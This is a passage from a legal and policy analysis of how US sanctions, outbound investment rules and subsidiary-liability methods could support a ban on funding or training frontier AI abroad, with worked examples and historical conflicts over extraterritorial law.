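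American executives at foreign companies would have to report any notifiable deal that they knowingly direct. The current rules apply to them only for prohibited deals. Press accounts differ on very small investments. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the new rule would apply only above $50,000, whereas Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says that floor would apply only to the duty to report. The difference would hardly matter to an AI laboratory, which needs far larger sums.

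Investors filed about 100 reports in the programme's first 21 months. Treasury had assumed in 2024 that they would file 318 a year, or about 560 over the same period. The shortfall could mean that investors avoided Chinese AI and chips, that Treasury's estimate was too high, or that many investors failed to report, but the number of reports alone is not enough to tell which.

### The tariff ruling and the limits of emergency powers

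In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports, but the Court held that that power does not include taxing them, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to do.

The ruling does little to weaken investment bans, because a ban on buying shares in a Chinese company raises no revenue and IEEPA expressly lets a president "prohibit" transactions involving foreign property. But the Court did not have to decide whether the outbound rule was lawful, so the ruling does not establish that it is.

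Three of the six justices in the majority also used the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before a president claims a power of vast economic importance. An investor could raise that doctrine against an emergency order stopping all American investment in foreign AI. The government would have a better answer than it had on tariffs, because IEEPA includes the word "prohibit". The investor would argue that Congress meant the law for hostile governments and their supporters, and never meant to let a president block investment in a whole industry in friendly countries.

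IEEPA would be a poor basis for an AI ban for other reasons too. It applies only to threats that come mainly from abroad, so a president could not use it to stop a purely American laboratory from training a model in Texas. He could declare that laboratories in London and Abu Dhabi posed a foreign threat, but he would struggle to explain why if American companies were free to do the same work. This would be easier if Congress had already banned the work at home.

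The Act also protects the exchange of publications and other informational materials, so an emergency order could cut off a foreign laboratory's American investors but could not stop Americans from sending it their published research. The next president could also end the emergency, so a company planning a five-year project might wait for the next election. A statute, by contrast, would stay in force until Congress changed it.

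### A Delaware fund and a laboratory in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a venture fund organised in Delaware owns 80 per cent of a Cayman Islands company, through which it invests abroad. The Cayman company wants to pay $200 million for new shares in a laboratory in Abu Dhabi. An American partner based in London and two British colleagues sit on the committee that will approve the deal.

```
Delaware fund                        US person
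 |
 |  owns 80%
 v
Cayman company                       not a US person
 |
 |  $200 million for new shares      American partner in London
 v                                   votes on the deal
Abu Dhabi laboratory                 plans a run of 10^26 operations
```

The laboratory will use the money to train a model with 10^26 operations. The outbound rule requires a report on an investment in a Chinese developer at a thousandth of that amount of computing, and prohibits the investment at a tenth.

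If the laboratory has no significant links to China, the deal is lawful today and nobody has to report it. The size of the training run makes no difference, because the computing thresholds apply only to companies that meet the test for Chinese links. Treasury's proposal would not change this, since the United Arab Emirates is not on the new list of countries either.

If Chinese investors owned half the laboratory, however, the rule would bar the Delaware fund from buying into it, even through the Cayman company, because it covers indirect purchases too. The fund would also have to take reasonable steps to stop foreign companies it controlled from making such deals. The maximum civil penalty would be $400 million, twice the value of the investment.

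The deal would usually be lawful if the Chinese investors held 49 per cent of the shares and votes, had no more than 49 per cent of the board's voting power and were not acting for the Chinese government. Under the proposed rule, it could still be illegal if a contract let the investors direct the laboratory's management.

| | Emirati laboratory, current rule | Half Chinese-owned, current rule | Worldwide ban on funding |
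|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware fund | May invest | May not invest | May not invest |
| Cayman company | May invest | Not bound itself, but the fund must try to stop it | Depends on how the ban treats foreign companies under American control |
| American partner in London | May vote | Must recuse herself | Must at least recuse herself |
| British partners in London | May vote | May vote | May vote |

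Even under a worldwide ban, the British partners could set up a new company without the Delaware fund and look for $200 million elsewhere. Gulf investors are an obvious source. The ban would still make the project harder to finance, particularly if other investors had been relying on the American fund to judge the laboratory's technology.

### What a worldwide funding ban would need

Treasury could not easily turn the outbound rule into a worldwide ban through regulation. COINS names the countries it covers, and Treasury's power to expand the programme concerns technologies. Naming Britain or the Emirates as a "country of concern" alongside North Korea would also be a gratuitous insult to a partner. The simplest solution would be a new statute that ignored the company's nationality:

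> No United States person may knowingly provide capital, credit or computing services, directly or indirectly, for a covered training run in any country.

The funding ban in S. 5493 also depends on what a system can do, regardless of who builds it. An investor could check the size of a training run more easily than the system's abilities. If the Abu Dhabi laboratory planned to use 25,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 116 days. The Delaware fund could ask for the number of chips and the planned dates, then calculate the size of the run itself.

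Congress should change Treasury's definition of "develop" before using it. A company in Berlin might take a model that an American company had trained with more than 10^25 operations, modify it substantially and sell it to hospitals. Under Treasury's definition, the Berlin company would be developing a model above the threshold, even though it had used very little computing of its own. Congress could avoid this by counting only new training. It might then want a separate rule for companies that remove a powerful model's safeguards, which takes little computing but could be dangerous.

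Treasury's outbound rule would not stop an American bank from making an ordinary loan to a Chinese AI developer, and it does not generally cover service contracts. The words "credit or computing services" would close this gap. A funding ban limited to shares and similar investments would also let the rest of Google keep paying DeepMind for research, so Congress would have to add such payments to the ban to cover them. Congress would also have to drop Treasury's exception for work that a subsidiary was already doing, or Alphabet could keep putting new capital into DeepMind's existing projects.

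Investments in conglomerates would be harder to judge. Suppose the Abu Dhabi laboratory belongs to an Emirati group that also owns hospitals and a telephone network, and the Delaware fund invests in the group. In similar cases involving Chinese subsidiaries, the U.S. Department of the Treasury asks whether the investor knew that its money was intended for the covered business. A statement in the group's prospectus that it was raising money for the laboratory would be enough to show that the fund knew.

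The Emirati group could easily leave that statement out. It could spend the Delaware fund's money on hospitals and use the hospitals' profits to buy chips. Congress could respond by banning investment in any company that controlled a forbidden laboratory, but this would also deprive the hospitals of American investment. As a compromise, Congress could adapt Treasury's 50 per cent test and apply the ban to a parent company only if the laboratory accounted for more than half of its spending. A large enough group could then run a very large laboratory without losing its American investors.

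A ban would need a separate rule for existing shareholders. The outbound rule restricts new deals and generally lets Americans keep stakes they acquired before it took effect. A ban that did the same would avoid forced sales to foreign buyers at low prices. It would also leave Americans with stakes, and perhaps board seats, in a laboratory doing work they could no longer lawfully fund. Congress could let them keep the shares but forbid them to vote for a covered training run.

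Congress could still use a list of approved countries, as Part 810 does for nuclear work. The outbound rule already lets Treasury exempt certain transactions involving countries that address similar security risks themselves. The United Arab Emirates would have little reason to qualify for such an exemption, because its own state funds could pay for the laboratory in Abu Dhabi.

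## Rules in force on foreign subsidiaries of American companies

Congress and Treasury have applied American rules to companies like London Ltd, the British subsidiary in the earlier example, in three ways. The Cuba sanctions bind the foreign company itself. The Iran sanctions restrict what the foreign company may do, but its American owner pays the fine for a violation. Treasury's outbound rule requires the owner to take "all reasonable steps" to stop the company from making a forbidden investment. None of these rules would stop London Ltd from training a large model today, but Congress could use any of the three methods in an AI ban.

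### Cuba: binding the subsidiary

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, applies the Cuba embargo to every "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Under 31 CFR 515.329, this includes any company, "wherever organized or doing business", that American companies, citizens or residents own or control. A Spanish hotel company with an American owner would therefore need a licence to run a hotel in Havana, even if all its staff were Spanish and Spain had no objection. S. 321, Hawley's bill on AI research with China, uses the same method.

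The Cuba definition sets no ownership percentage and does not mention indirect ownership, but OFAC counts indirect ownership. *OFAC Case No. CU 2016 334368 1*, which concerns medical devices for Cuba, describes how OFAC treated a Chinese company as subject to US jurisdiction because an American owned it through a British Virgin Islands company.

OFAC can fine foreign subsidiaries that its rules cover. In January 2012 Illinois Tool Works, an American manufacturer, bought AppliChem, a German maker of laboratory chemicals, and told it to stop selling to Cuba. AppliChem's former owners, who had stayed on as managers, continued the sales. In February 2019 OFAC fined AppliChem itself about $5.5 million. A German company with no American owner, customers or bank accounts could probably have ignored such a fine, but the Cuba rules would not have covered that company.

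The Cuba rules rest on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which a president can no longer use to start a new programme in peacetime. But the rules on Iranian assets that followed the 1979 hostage crisis, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, used a nearly identical definition and cited IEEPA. A president therefore has a precedent for using IEEPA to bind foreign subsidiaries by emergency order.

### Iran: fining the parent

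Before 2012, US sanctions on Iran applied to American companies and their foreign branches but generally not to their foreign subsidiaries, according to TURBOFAC's *OFAC IRAN IFSR 31 CFR 561.202*, a commentary in a commercial database. Halliburton, the Texas oil services company, worked in Iran until 2007 through a subsidiary registered in the Cayman Islands and based in Dubai.

Congress closed this gap in August 2012 with section 218 of the Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act. OFAC implemented the change that December by amending its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012). The new rule, 31 CFR 560.215, forbids a foreign entity that a US person owns or controls from "knowingly engaging in any transaction" with Iran that the US person could not lawfully make. The rule did not change the definition of a US person. According to *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215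 and 560.556*, no other sanctions programme based on IEEPA extends most of its prohibitions to all American-owned foreign companies.

Under this rule, an American owns or controls a foreign company by holding at least half of its shares by vote or value, holding a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controlling its actions, policies or personnel decisions. OFAC explains that if the company breaks the rule, the American owner faces the civil penalty "to the same extent" as if the owner had done the business itself. The foreign company must have known, or had reason to know, that it was dealing with Iran, but the owner can be penalized without having known.

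Three settlements show how this works when a subsidiary deceives its parent.

| Parent | Subsidiary | Settlement | Business with Iran | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kollmorgen | Elsim, Turkey | February 2019 | $14,867 | $13,381 |
| Stanley Black & Decker | Jiangsu Guoqiang Tools, China | March 2019 | About $3.2 million | $1,869,144 |
| Berkshire Hathaway | Iscar Turkey | October 2020 | $383,443 | $4,144,651 |

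Kollmorgen, a Virginia maker of motors and control equipment, learned before it bought Elsim in 2013 that Elsim had Iranian customers. It trained Elsim's staff in the sanctions rules and made senior managers certify every quarter that they were doing no business with Iran. The managers sent technicians to Iran anyway, threatened to dismiss those who refused and recorded the trips as holidays. Kollmorgen found out when an employee complained through its ethics hotline, and reported the violations to OFAC. OFAC gave Kollmorgen credit for its precautions but still made it pay. It also put the Elsim manager it held responsible on a sanctions list that bars Americans from dealing with him.

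Before Stanley Black & Decker bought a majority of Jiangsu Guoqiang in 2013, it insisted that the company stop selling to Iran. It also gave training and obtained written promises from the Chinese managers. The managers still resumed the sales through trading companies and created false shipping documents. OFAC faulted Stanley for having no procedures to monitor or audit its new subsidiary.

Managers at Iscar Turkey sold cutting tools to a Turkish distributor, knowing it would send them on to Iran. They used private email accounts and put false names on invoices to hide this from Berkshire, which had repeatedly told its subsidiaries about the sanctions. OFAC treated the case as egregious, its category for the most serious violations, and Berkshire paid almost eleven times the value of the sales even though it had reported them itself.

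These cases suggest that training and written promises achieve little if a subsidiary's managers are determined to ignore them. A parent might detect a forbidden training run more easily than a box of cutting tools, especially if the parent pays for the computers. But a subsidiary with its own computing contract could describe the run as something else, just as Elsim described business trips as holidays.

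IEEPA's usual maximum penalty, twice the value of the transaction, would be hard to apply to a training run, which has no buyer. For an AI ban, Congress would have to base the penalty on something else, such as the cost of the computing. Doubling that cost would give a penalty of $400 million for a $200 million run. Alphabet, with revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, could decide that a leading model was worth the penalty. Losing the charter that S. 5493 would require for AI work in the United States would be a much stronger deterrent.

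Presidents have sometimes relaxed the subsidiary rules through licensing. From 1975 until Congress intervened in 1992, Treasury licensed much of the trade between Cuba and American-owned companies in other countries. From January 2016, as part of the nuclear agreement, OFAC let American-owned foreign companies do most kinds of business with Iran, while their parents remained largely barred. It withdrew that permission in 2018 after the United States left the agreement. If an AI ban gave officials the same discretion, London Ltd might get a licence because Britain had complained, whether or not its work was safe.

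Another licence in the Iran rules, 31 CFR 560.556, lets American-owned foreign companies do whatever a general licence allows Americans to do. An AI ban should include a similar licence. Otherwise a safety project could be lawful at the parent's office in California but illegal at its subsidiary in London.

### The outbound rule: taking "all reasonable steps"

Under the outbound rule (31 CFR 850.302), a US person must take "all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" any deal by its controlled foreign entity that would be illegal for a US person. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* lists failure to take these steps as a violation by the US person. The rule does not bind the foreign company or automatically penalise its owner for such a deal.

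A US person controls a foreign company by holding more than half of the votes in it or of the voting power on its board. A fund's general partner or investment adviser also controls the fund, whatever the size of their stake. The US Treasury chose a clear test so that US persons could easily tell which companies they controlled.

An American parent can control a foreign company through another subsidiary. Suppose Parent Inc. holds 60 per cent of the votes in an Irish company, which holds 60 per cent of the votes in London Ltd. Treasury attributes the Irish company's whole stake in London Ltd to Parent Inc., so Parent Inc. controls London Ltd, although multiplying the two stakes gives only 36 per cent.

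If Parent Inc. held exactly half of the Irish company and the Irish company held 80 per cent of London Ltd, Treasury would attribute only half of that stake, or 40 per cent, to Parent Inc., and London Ltd would fall outside the rule. If Parent Inc. then bought 15 per cent of London Ltd directly, its total would rise to 55 per cent and the rule would apply again.

In judging whether a parent did enough, Treasury considers five factors in particular:

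- whether the parent and subsidiary signed agreements about complying with the rule;
- whether the parent had voting or other governance rights in the subsidiary, and used them;
- whether both companies held regular training and required internal reports;
- whether they had documented internal controls and reviewed them periodically;
- whether they tested or audited those controls.

Treasury can also consider other facts, and it judges whether the parent's steps were reasonable in the circumstances. One commenter on the draft rule doubted that an owner with 51 per cent of the votes could stop a subsidiary from making a prohibited deal. Treasury replied that it was reasonable to expect such an owner to influence how the subsidiary complied.

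Under this standard, Kollmorgen might have avoided liability for Elsim because it had trained the staff, required regular reports and run a hotline that worked. Stanley, which had done no audits, would have had a weaker defence. The standard is fairer than the Iran rule to a parent whose subsidiary lies to it. But if the parent has done everything it reasonably could and the subsidiary makes the deal anyway, neither has broken the outbound rule.

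The duty to report is stricter. If a controlled foreign entity makes a deal that an American would have to report, the parent must report it, however careful the parent has been.

### The ban on helping

The Iran regulations also bar a US person from approving, financing, facilitating or guaranteeing a foreign person's transaction that would be illegal for an American (31 CFR 560.208). A related provision, reproduced by CustomsMobile, treats approving, financing or guaranteeing forbidden trade with Iran as taking part in it. These bans apply whether or not the American owns any of the foreign company.

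A parent cannot avoid the ban by giving up its right to approve the deal. OFAC treats it as facilitation if an American company changes its own procedures, or a foreign affiliate's, so that the affiliate can go ahead without the approval it previously needed. Passing an Iranian customer's order to the affiliate also counts as facilitation. If Parent Inc. normally had to approve any training run costing more than $50 million, a similar rule for AI would stop it from waiving that requirement for London Ltd after the AI ban took effect.

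The outbound rule has no ban as broad as the one on facilitation in rules like those for Iran. Its nearest equivalent forbids Americans to "knowingly direct" a foreign company's prohibited deal. When the programme began in 2023, LexBlog described this as similar to facilitation but expected Treasury to interpret it differently. The final rule is narrower because an American employee with no authority over the foreign company's decisions does not count as directing a deal, even if the same work could count as facilitating one.

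For an AI ban, the facilitation rule could matter more than any definition of control. A subsidiary that depends on its group as heavily as DeepMind Technologies does could not train a large model for long without its parent's help. But the rule would not stop a subsidiary that already had enough money and computing power of its own.

### The London subsidiary's training run

Suppose Parent Inc., an American laboratory, owns all of London Ltd, whose directors and engineers are British and live in Britain. They are halfway through a training run on rented servers in Norway when an American ban takes effect. The directors want to finish the run, since British law allows the work and London Ltd has already paid for the servers in its own name.

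| Method used in the ban | Is London Ltd bound? | When is Parent Inc. liable? |
|---|---|---|
| US persons only | No | If it helps with the run |
| Cuba | Yes | If it helps with the run |
| Iran | Yes, but the penalty falls on its parent | Whenever London Ltd knowingly continues |
| Outbound rule | No | If it fails to take all reasonable steps, or directs the run |

If the ban covered only US persons and the help they give, Parent Inc. would have to stop sending money, code and advice. It would not have to intervene, though, and London Ltd could lawfully finish the run on the servers it had already paid for.

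Under the Cuba method, London Ltd would break American law by continuing the banned work. The US government could fine it and seize any property in the United States. If all its property were in Britain or Norway, the fine would be difficult to collect, because English courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. The directors could also be personally liable if Congress made it an offence to cause a company to violate the ban, as IEEPA does for sanctions.

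Under the Iran method, Parent Inc., whose property American courts can reach, would have to pay even if London Ltd had promised to stop and then carried on secretly. Parent Inc. would have a strong reason to replace London Ltd's directors and send someone to check the servers. British company law lets shareholders with a simple majority of the votes remove a director, so Parent Inc. could remove them without asking an American court to give orders in London. A British law against complying with the ban could make that much harder.

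Under the outbound method, Parent Inc. would probably have to take the same steps, because a sole owner that only sent a letter would not have used its shareholder rights. The methods would lead to different results if the engineers also hid the run from the new directors. Under the outbound method, Parent Inc. might then have a complete defence, and London Ltd would not have violated the American ban.

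The Iran method is the better model for a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe. Treasury's five factors could still help set the size of the parent's penalty, so that careful companies paid less. A parent that had to pay the full amount however careful it was would have little reason to spend money on audits, except to avoid getting caught.

The choice of method would matter more if British investors owned 40 per cent of London Ltd. Parent Inc. could still replace the directors, but the British shareholders might ask an English court for relief, arguing that it was sacrificing their company to satisfy an American law. Whether Parent Inc. had to fight that case or could give in would depend on what counted as a reasonable step. Under the Iran method, it would be liable for the run whether or not it fought.

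### Selling the subsidiary

Parent Inc. could also sell London Ltd, or enough of it to fall below the threshold for control. The tests differ most when an American company keeps half the shares or slightly less.

| What Parent Inc. keeps | Control under the outbound rule | Control under the Iran rule |
|---|---|---|
| 51 per cent of shares and votes | Yes | Yes |
| 50 per cent of shares and votes, half the board | No | Yes |
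| 49 per cent of shares and votes, a minority of the board | No | Only if it still controls the company in practice |
| 30 per cent, with a contractual right to choose the management | No | Probably |

Under a ban that copied the outbound test, Parent Inc. could sell half of London Ltd to a Gulf fund and no longer have to prevent the run. S. 321 borrows the test used to screen foreign investment into the United States. That test, set out in eCFR's *Control*, includes power held through a "dominant minority" of the votes. Lawyers can disagree about who dominates a company, which makes the test less predictable but also harder to evade by selling a single share.

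Parent Inc. could instead distribute London Ltd's shares to its own stockholders. If ten unrelated American funds each held a tenth, Americans would own the whole company, but none of them would control it under the outbound test, which requires a single US person to hold a majority. Treasury adds Chinese stakes together when it decides whether a foreign company counts as Chinese. Congress could do the same with American stakes, but it would then have to decide which of the funds was responsible for stopping the run.

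Some restrictions would remain after a sale. Americans could not work on the training run if the ban covered US persons wherever they were. A facilitation rule would stop Parent Inc. from supplying computing power or technical advice, and a funding ban would stop it from investing more. Parent Inc. could keep its remaining shares unless Congress forbade that too, and it might profit from a model it could not lawfully have trained.

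The sale could do more harm than anything Parent Inc. did afterwards, because the buyer would get the engineers, the code and the half-trained model. The Iran law encouraged sales by sparing American parents from penalties for their subsidiaries' business with Iran if they sold those subsidiaries, or ended their business with them, by 6 February 2013. That was reasonable for sanctions meant to separate American companies from Iran, but the same provision in an AI ban would let the forbidden work continue under a new owner.

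The British government would have some say over the buyer, because it must approve purchases of more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sectors, including AI. But ministers might welcome a takeover by a local investor. Congress could require Parent Inc. to end the run and delete the unfinished model before selling. It could order this directly, because Parent Inc. is an American company and would still control London Ltd at the time.

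The engineers would still know how to train the model. They could resign, set up a British company with money from a Gulf fund and start again. No American would own or control the new company, so none of the three methods would cover it.

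## Disputes in which other governments resisted US law

Parent Inc., the American owner in the earlier example, could stop its British subsidiary's training run only if British courts and ministers allowed it. Since the 1960s, several foreign courts and governments have ordered American-owned companies to continue business that Washington had forbidden. The United States backed down in some of these disputes. In others, the companies quietly obeyed Washington because they needed American customers and banks more than they feared their own governments.

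### Trailers for China, 1965

Fruehauf France, a majority American-owned maker of lorry trailers, had agreed to supply trailers to the French company Berliet, which planned to export them to China. The US Treasury objected that this would break its embargo on China, and Fruehauf's American management told Fruehauf France to cancel the contract. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf France from it.

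The company's president, Raoul Massardy, resigned, and he and the other French directors took the dispute to a commercial court. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of Fruehauf France's exports. Cancelling the contract would have exposed the company to more than five million francs in damages, and over 600 French employees would have lost their jobs if it collapsed. The court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision, putting the company's survival ahead of the wishes of its majority shareholders. The Treasury then dropped the matter, reasoning that the Americans no longer controlled the company.

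The French judges could intervene because French directors asked them to. Alphabet owns all of DeepMind Technologies through other companies, so DeepMind has no minority shareholders who might go to court. An administrator would also have little to run, because DeepMind Technologies relies on the rest of its group for computers and staff. Fruehauf France had a factory and only needed to finish the trailers. The Fruehauf case is a better guide to what might happen to a joint venture that has local shareholders and its own data centre.

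### The Siberian pipeline, 1982

After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European factories could still make much of the equipment, so in June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licences. The ban covered contracts these companies had already signed.

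Dresser France, which belonged to Dresser Industries of Dallas, had agreed to supply the pipeline's contractors with 21 compressors. The French government requisitioned them, so employees who refused to deliver them risked punishment in France. On 26 August a Soviet ship left for Riga with the first three. Two hours later the US Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technical data, and got it the same day (Appleton, 1984, *Dresser Industries*). Twelve days later officials narrowed the order to oil and gas.

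Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid companies to comply with foreign trade rules that harm British interests. Ministers forbade four companies to comply with the American ban, including subsidiaries of American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), French, British, Italian and German companies had all defied the ban by October.

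Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with a Texan parent, tried to obey the US export ban by refusing to deliver geophones (instruments that detect vibrations in the ground) that its French customer was sending to the Soviet Union. The customer sued, and in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. The court treated Sensor as Dutch because it existed under Dutch law, so the United States could not rely on nationality to justify jurisdiction over it. As Appleton reads the judgment, the court left an exception for cases in which American national security or creditworthiness was at stake. It did not think the dispute over Poland qualified.

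That exception might help the United States enforce an AI ban abroad. Reagan was punishing the Soviet Union, and nobody thought the geophones themselves endangered Americans. A Dutch judge who believed that a model being trained in the Netherlands could kill Americans might find that the United States had a right to protect itself. But evidence that convinced the judge would probably also convince the Dutch government to stop the training run under its own law. The exception would matter most if Dutch ministers rejected the evidence, but a Dutch court would then be reluctant to accept it.

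In August the European Community (1982) formally objected to Washington about the controls. Reagan lifted them on 13 November, while Poland was still under martial law. European governments had agreed to talks on trade with the Soviet bloc but had not stopped the pipeline. Cogswell's *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* examines those talks. Appleton calls the sanctions an overwhelming failure. Experts at the time expected them to delay the project by months rather than years, and the Soviet Union could have used its own smaller compressors.

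Washington's order against Dresser France had little force partly because the company said it already had all the American technology it needed for the contract. A laboratory halfway through a training run may be in the same position, with its chips installed and its code written. An American cut-off would begin to matter when the laboratory needed newer chips for its next model. American pressure would grow with time because AI laboratories replace their hardware every few years, whereas pipeline compressors can run for decades.

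### Europe's blocking statute

Foreign companies with no American owner can also face American penalties, called secondary sanctions, for dealing with a third country. In 1996, Congress adopted several against foreign companies that did business in Cuba, Iran and Libya. The European Union responded that year with Regulation 2271/96, designed to nullify the effects of those sanctions in Europe, according to *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute*.

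The EU regulation is a blocking statute, a law that forbids people and companies to comply with another country's extraterritorial rules. It binds companies incorporated in the EU, including American-owned subsidiaries, which need the European Commission's permission to comply with the American measures. European courts may not enforce those measures, and a company that loses money because of them can sue to recover it. The regulation applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, so the EU would have to add an American AI ban to the list. Adding US sanctions on Iran in 2018 took about two months.

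European resistance had some success over Cuba. The EU also complained to the World Trade Organization, and successive American presidents suspended the part of the 1996 law that let Americans sue foreign companies for using property Cuba had confiscated. President Trump let that part take effect in 2019. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers because an American investment fund was buying the bank. Austria opened proceedings against BAWAG under its blocking rules, and the bank then obtained an American exemption and restored the accounts.

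Europe was much less successful in resisting US sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total gave up its stake in an Iranian gas field in 2018, even though the blocking statute forbade it to leave for the sake of complying with US sanctions. EU imports from Iran fell by more than 90 per cent between 2018 and 2019, mainly because refiners stopped buying Iranian oil. Such a steep fall in one year is strong evidence that most companies feared the US government more than the EU, although some would have left anyway because Iran was a risky place to invest.

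The EU's Court of Justice considered the problem in *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021). Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone and internet services to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. It ended the contracts less than two weeks after the US reimposed its sanctions in November 2018, according to Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021). The Telekom group made about half its turnover in the United States, so it had far more to lose there than the bank's business was worth.

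The court held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. A court can then cancel the termination, but only under certain conditions, according to Agence Europe's *EU blocking statute can be invoked in civil proceedings*. One condition is that keeping the contract must not harm the company disproportionately. The German court that referred the case doubted that companies had much protection, because the Commission gives permission to comply with sanctions sparingly and a risk of economic loss is not enough to obtain it, according to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*.

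An AI laboratory could often avoid this trap. An American-owned company in Paris that abandoned a training run could say that the model had become too expensive or that another design looked more promising, and outsiders would find it hard to prove otherwise. There may also be no customer to complain about a cancelled training run, whereas Bank Melli could sue because it had lost a service.

### China's counter-measures

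China's commerce ministry adopted blocking rules in January 2021, and the country's legislature passed a law against foreign sanctions that June. Morgan Lewis' *China issues new regulations on countering foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) lists several later additions, including March 2025 regulations that allow exit bans and the seizure of intellectual property.

An early conflict over AI came in May 2025, when BIS announced that using certain Huawei AI chips "anywhere in the world" would break US export controls. China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce the US restrictions might be breaking Chinese law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). BIS dropped the phrase from its press release but kept the underlying guidance (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*).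 The change made the US claim sound less sweeping but gave companies little more freedom to use the chips.

China's commerce ministry first used its blocking rules on 2 May 2026, when it forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries over Iranian oil. The order binds foreigners in China and the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). Anyone who disobeys it may be fined, and Chinese companies can sue for losses caused by another company's compliance with the sanctions.

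Beijing was more cautious with its own banks. Its financial regulator advised the largest ones to pause new loans to the same five refiners, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The advice came before 1 May, and Reuters could not immediately confirm it, according to The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners*. If the report is right, officials tried to protect the banks' access to dollars just before publicly ordering companies to ignore the US sanctions. Companies can seek exemptions from the order if compliance would cause exceptional hardship, according to Fortune (2026).

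Decree 835, which China's State Council issued in April 2026, goes further by letting officials put foreign companies and individuals on a "Malicious Entities List" for following foreign rules that China considers unjustified. It may also cover what they do outside China. Officials had used the decree twice by the end of November, both times to forbid help with EU subsidy investigations, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). The investigations concerned Nuctech, a maker of security equipment, and the online retailer JD.com.

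On 30 November the US government warned American companies that China could punish them for obeying American export laws (ABC News, *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry replied that its measures were defensive and that law-abiding companies had nothing to fear (Xinhua, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*, 2026).

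The 2021 rules behind the refinery order focus on foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026*. A ban that only required American engineers to leave Chinese laboratories would not fit those rules well. Decree 835 is broader, and Beijing could try to use it if a ban also covered the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies.

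### How other countries came to ban foreign bribery

American law has also spread abroad without such disputes. Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, after hundreds of American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. The Act barred Americans, American companies and companies with securities on American markets from bribing foreign officials to win business. It did not directly bind foreign subsidiaries. Companies outside these groups could still pay bribes, and Germany let its companies deduct them from their taxable income.

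American exporters complained that they were losing contracts to rivals that paid bribes. In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement against foreign bribery through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich exporting countries. Corruption scandals in Europe in the 1990s weakened resistance there to an agreement. In December 1997 the members and several other countries signed a convention that required each of them to make foreign bribery a crime and to accept reviews by the others. In 1998 Congress extended the American law to cover bribes that Americans paid entirely abroad.

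The OECD convention against bribing foreign officials came 20 years after the US ban, and enforcement took longer. Britain passed a modern bribery law only in 2010, after years of criticism from OECD reviewers. China is not a party to the OECD convention, but it had joined a separate United Nations convention against corruption, and in 2011 it made bribing foreign officials a crime.

The agreement was possible because governments already punished people who bribed their own officials, so they could hardly defend bribing another country's. Each exporting country also stood to gain if its rivals' companies stopped. This second reason would apply to an AI ban, because American laboratories that had to stop work would want their foreign competitors to stop too. Few countries can train the largest models, so the negotiations could involve only a few governments.

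A ban on advanced AI would lack the first advantage, because governments boast about their AI laboratories. It would also take away a laboratory's main product, while an exporter who stops paying bribes can still sell turbines. Twenty years would be far too slow for supporters of a ban who expect superintelligence within a few years. A frightening accident might speed up the process, as the scandals did for bribery, but nobody can count on one that is bad enough to change minds and mild enough to recover from.

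Once other countries had their own bribery laws, they could keep enforcing them even if the United States stopped enforcing its own. President Trump paused new enforcement of the American law in February 2025, and officials issued narrower guidelines that June. Between those dates, British, French and Swiss prosecutors announced a joint taskforce against bribery. If an AI ban existed only in American law, other countries would have no ban of their own to enforce during such a pause.

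### The defence of foreign compulsion

A company that breaks an American law because another government forced it to can plead foreign compulsion. Under the Fourth Restatement, a federal court has discretion to excuse the violation or reduce the penalty if the company faced severe punishment under the other country's law and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

Dresser raised this defence in 1982, citing the French requisition order. The US government answered that Dresser France had not tried to escape the order and had encouraged French officials to issue it. As Appleton describes, the government also produced testimony that the head of Dresser's compressor group had the authority to tell the French company which government to obey. The courts refused to suspend the American penalty while the case continued, but never ruled on the defence, because Reagan lifted the controls first.

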